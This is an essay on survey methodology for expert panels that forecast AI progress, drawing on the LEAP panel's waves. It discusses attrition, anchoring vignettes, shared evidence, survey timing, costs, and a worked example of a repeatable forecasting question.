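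Drop-out was heaviest at the start. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by 4% between the second and third. The 23% figure is hard to reconcile with LEAP's own count of 277 experts in the second wave, a fall of at most 18% from 339. The two documents may count incomplete surveys differently.

Nearly all of LEAP's questions are about the future. The latest wave with published results appears to be the tenth, from June and July 2026. Its questions, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, cover topics such as life expectancy and economic growth under slow or rapid AI progress.

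A panel's ratings of current AI should rise whenever AI improves, but its forecasts for 2040 should rise only when AI improves faster than the panel expected. The forecasts can therefore stay flat during very rapid progress if the panel expected it.

### One question, nine months apart

In its first wave, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; Level 9 is a technology of the millennium; and Level 10 is the technology of an epoch, comparable to the rise of humans. LEAP asked the question again in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

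The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from people who took part both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| Average expected level in 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| April–May 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Change | +0.20 | +0.39 | +0.07 |

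The share of these experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

New members can't explain the rise, because the same people answered both times, and chance probably can't either. About 15% of participants raised their answer by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. If individual changes follow a bell curve, those shares imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. The panel had only 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the 264 participants were experts. The average expert change would then have a standard error of about 0.06, less than a third of the 0.20 rise.

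Members who answered in both years may have raised their expectations because they saw AI advance faster than they had predicted, or because they realized they had been too cautious in 2025. The meaning of the levels may also have changed. The institute's 2025 report illustrated Level 9 with the printing press and the Industrial Revolution, while the 2026 report used agriculture. If the questionnaire changed in the same way, Level 9 became harder to reach, and expectations may have risen more than the table shows.

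The institute's post gives no response rate, but the panel had 339 experts and 60 superforecasters in its first three waves, so the 264 who stayed are about two-thirds of the original group. If the missing third found AI less interesting or less impressive than those who stayed, the average for the whole original group might have risen less.

### Forecasts that time has tested

Some of the outcomes LEAP's panel forecast have already happened, often years earlier than it expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the programming forecast below, and Todd compares several other forecasts with later results.

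| Question | Typical expert forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (mathematics) | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (programming) | 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem | 10% chance by 2027 | OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026 |
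| Share of work that AI assists | About 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Every forecast was too low, though the same burst of progress probably caused most of the errors. Panel members who keep seeing results like these have good reason to raise all their answers, and this learning makes later waves hard to compare with earlier ones.

The programming result also shows how a small test can exaggerate a change. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the score came from 15 problems, of which the new model, GPT-5.2, had solved five. The best four earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems. The best single model's score therefore rose from one to five, while the number of problems solved by at least one model rose only from three to five.

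### Replacing members without breaking the series

Panel members should serve fixed terms, perhaps of three years, with a third of them replaced each year. If no one were replaced, the panel would shrink and its members' knowledge would become outdated. Departing and incoming members should both answer the same round. If the old membership gives 50% in that round and the new membership gives 56%, the organisers know that six percentage points of any later rise came from the change of members.

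Rotation also allows a rough check on learning, because the organisers can compare veterans with newcomers, who haven't had the same practice. But suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, and ten newcomers join 30 veterans. The gap between the two groups' averages then has a standard error of about seven points, so only a gap of at least 14 points would be convincing. To detect a smaller one, the organisers would have to pool several years of newcomers.

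Comparing only returning members, as LEAP did, is simple and worth doing in every round. Suppose 20 members of a panel say 30% and 20 say 70%, and ten of those who said 30% leave before the next round. The panel's average rises from 50% to about 57% even if nobody changes their answer. The 30 people who remain also averaged about 57% in the first round, so comparing only their answers correctly shows no change. However, the comparison still leaves out the views of the ten who left. NIMLAS (2026), a University of Michigan review of drop-out in long-running studies, describes attrition as non-random when those who remain no longer represent the original sample or the population it came from.

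High participation in a new panel may not last. NORC's *The Lifecycle of a Probability Panelist* describes a "honeymoon" of six to nine months among members of AmeriSpeak, a large panel of American households, followed by a slow decline in participation. Reported response rates can hide this decline because survey companies often give only the share of current members who answered, according to NORC's *Response Rate Transparency in Panels*. If organisers invite 400 experts, 80 join, 40 are still members two years later and 36 of those answer, the reported rate would be 90%, even though only 45% of those who joined and 9% of those invited answered. A panel should publish all three figures.

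Members who stay can change too. *Panels They Are a-Changin’*, by the American survey company SSRS, warns that a panel's overall make-up can look stable while many individuals in it change, and recommends updating their profiles regularly. In AI, an academic who joins a company between rounds gains inside knowledge and perhaps shares in the company. The organisers need to know about the move, or they will mistake it for a change of mind among academics.

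### Keeping the standard still

The most direct way to check whether a panel's standard has changed is to ask its members about an old system again. An anchor item is a question or described case that organisers repeat unchanged for this purpose. Suppose members estimate in December that System X would complete 40% of a set of tasks. In June they estimate 34% for System X, with the same software around it, and 46% for the new System Y. A chart of the best system at each date would show a rise of six points, but the June estimates put System Y 12 points above System X. The 12-point difference is probably a better estimate of how much AI improved, because the same people judged both systems in the same month.

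The fall from 40% to 34% could mean that members became stricter or that they learned System X was worse than they had thought. Organisers can tell these explanations apart with an anchoring vignette, a short description of an imaginary case that every member rates. The description includes all the relevant facts, so members can't learn anything new about the case. Survey researchers developed the technique mainly to compare people who mean different standards by the same words.

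The table shows one member's ratings, from 0 to 10, of how well AI systems process expense claims. The three cases are vignettes that stay the same.

| | December 2026 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: gets 170 of 200 claims right | 3 | 2 |
| Case B: gets 184 right | 5 | 3 |
| Case C: gets 196 right | 8 | 6 |
| Best current system | 5 | 5 |

The member rated the best current system 5 in both 2026 and 2027. In 2026 that matched their rating for Case B, and in 2027 it fell between their ratings for B and C. This member has become stricter and also thinks AI has improved, and the two changes cancelled out in the rating.

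Vignettes work only if panel members apply the same standard to imaginary systems as to real ones. Someone who forgives a famous product's mistakes may not forgive the same mistakes in an imaginary system. Where possible, organisers should avoid this problem by asking for an expected success rate instead. Vignettes are most useful when quality is hard to express as a rate, as with a research paper or a negotiated contract.

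LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence also uses a fixed baseline. It requires AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, "based on 2025 performance". Without that date, the standard would rise as professionals used better AI. However, LEAP will settle the question as yes only if more than half of its own members agree that such AI exists. If 40% of academics and 80% of industry experts agreed, the panel of 30 academics and ten industry experts would be at exactly 50%, and the answer would be no. With 20 of each, it would be yes. The organisers therefore need to fix each group's weight long before the vote.

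### Giving everyone the same evidence

LEAP gives all its members the same background and past figures for each question, which reduces differences in what they happen to know. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that this also makes members less independent.

An error in the summary shown to a panel reaches every member. When LEAP asked how much work AI would assist, it showed members a starting figure of 2%, from an early version of a study. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Members who forecast 4% for the end of 2025 therefore thought they were predicting a doubling, but their forecast was slightly below the revised midpoint for a year earlier. If LEAP asked again with the corrected figure, the forecasts would probably rise, partly because of the correction.

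Organisers should archive each summary that members read and have them answer both before and after reading it. The first answers show what members knew on their own, and the difference between the two sets shows how much the summary changed their answers.

Hands-on trials would help more with capabilities that have little published evidence. Each member could spend an hour with the same system, in the same setup, on tasks the organisers picked at random. If 40 members tried five different tasks each, the panel would have 200 results. It should pool and publish them, because it would then have run a small test and would no longer have to rely on impressions.

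### How quickly a reading ages

Part of LEAP's eighth wave went out of date while members were still answering it. When the wave opened on 20 April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time on METR's benchmark took a person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Members who responded after that had an easier question to answer. Organisers should record when each member answers, and either close the survey within days of opening it or tell members to ignore anything that happens after a fixed date.

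The next wave, which closed on 10 June, asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days later, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute ruled that this didn't count because the models had already been released. LEAP had written its rule in advance, which may have prevented months of argument among members.

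A panel's longer-range forecasts can also go out of date quickly. In its summary of the fifth wave on 23 February 2026, the institute said that people expected AI to surpass top human forecasters "within the next few years", as quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Good Judgment is the company that organises the superforecasters, so it has an interest in the matter. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July the institute had announced that AI was probably level with skilled forecasters on the institute's own benchmark. The expectation may still prove right, since being level is not the same as surpassing them. But a reader who took the February summary to mean that AI was still far behind would have been badly out of date within five months.

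Asking more often is expensive. The median LEAP expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, or nearly nine hours over 12 surveys, and earns $2,000 a year for completing them all. At that rate, a panel of 40 would cost $80,000 a year in fees. Adding an hour of hands-on work each month at the same hourly pay would raise the total to nearly $190,000 and each member's time to about 21 hours. The OECD had trouble recruiting experts for much less. Paying experts doesn't guarantee careful answers either. Todd calls his own LEAP forecasts "rushed".

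Monthly figures may also be too noisy to use. If each member's answer varies randomly by 15 points between rounds, the average of 40 members varies by about 2.4 points, and the difference between two rounds by about 3.4. A monthly change of less than about seven points would then be hard to distinguish from noise.

AI models can answer far more often than human experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which several leading models estimate the risk of catastrophes in near real time. But replacing an old model with a new one changes the panel's membership, and models that rate AI capabilities would be rating themselves or competing models. Models seem more useful for spotting news that should prompt an early round.

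For human panelists, a quarterly round on each capability is probably a better compromise, with an extra round when an important model appears. A panel tracking 24 capabilities could cover eight each month. Quarterly hands-on trials would bring the fees for 40 members to about $116,000.

### A complete question

The negotiation example from the start can become a question that a panel could repeat and eventually score. System X stands for a model whose weights anyone can download, so the organisers can store it and test it years later.

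| Part | What members read |
|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate the price and terms of a supply contract worth less than $1 million, by email, from a client's two-page brief. |
| Conditions | System X, with the software and settings that the organisers stored on 1 December 2026. It has web access, five working days and $50 of computing per contract. No human helps it, and the seller doesn't know whether the buyer is a person. |
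| Success threshold | A purchasing manager with ten years' experience negotiates from the same brief without AI. System X succeeds if at least two of three judges, who don't know who negotiated which contract, rate its terms as good as the manager's or better. Any term on the attached list of harmful terms counts as failure. |
| Evidence supplied | Every trial the organisers know of, with its funder; ten email exchanges chosen at random; one hour's use of System X on practice briefs. |
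| Response scale | Out of 200 such contracts, in what percentage would System X succeed? Give a middle estimate, a figure you are 95% sure it would exceed and one you are 95% sure it would not. Then give the probability, from 0% to 100%, that it would succeed in at least half. You may answer "no opinion". Name your main evidence. |
| Later scoring | If the organisers run the 200-contract trial by the end of 2028, they will score your probability with the Brier score and check whether the result falls within your range. If fewer than 150 contracts finish, they will publish the question as unscored. |

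Members would answer before and after seeing the evidence, and rate the same three vignettes each time. In later rounds they would answer again for System X, then for the best system available that day. The organisers would score only the December 2026 answers, since later ones could draw on evidence that nobody had then.
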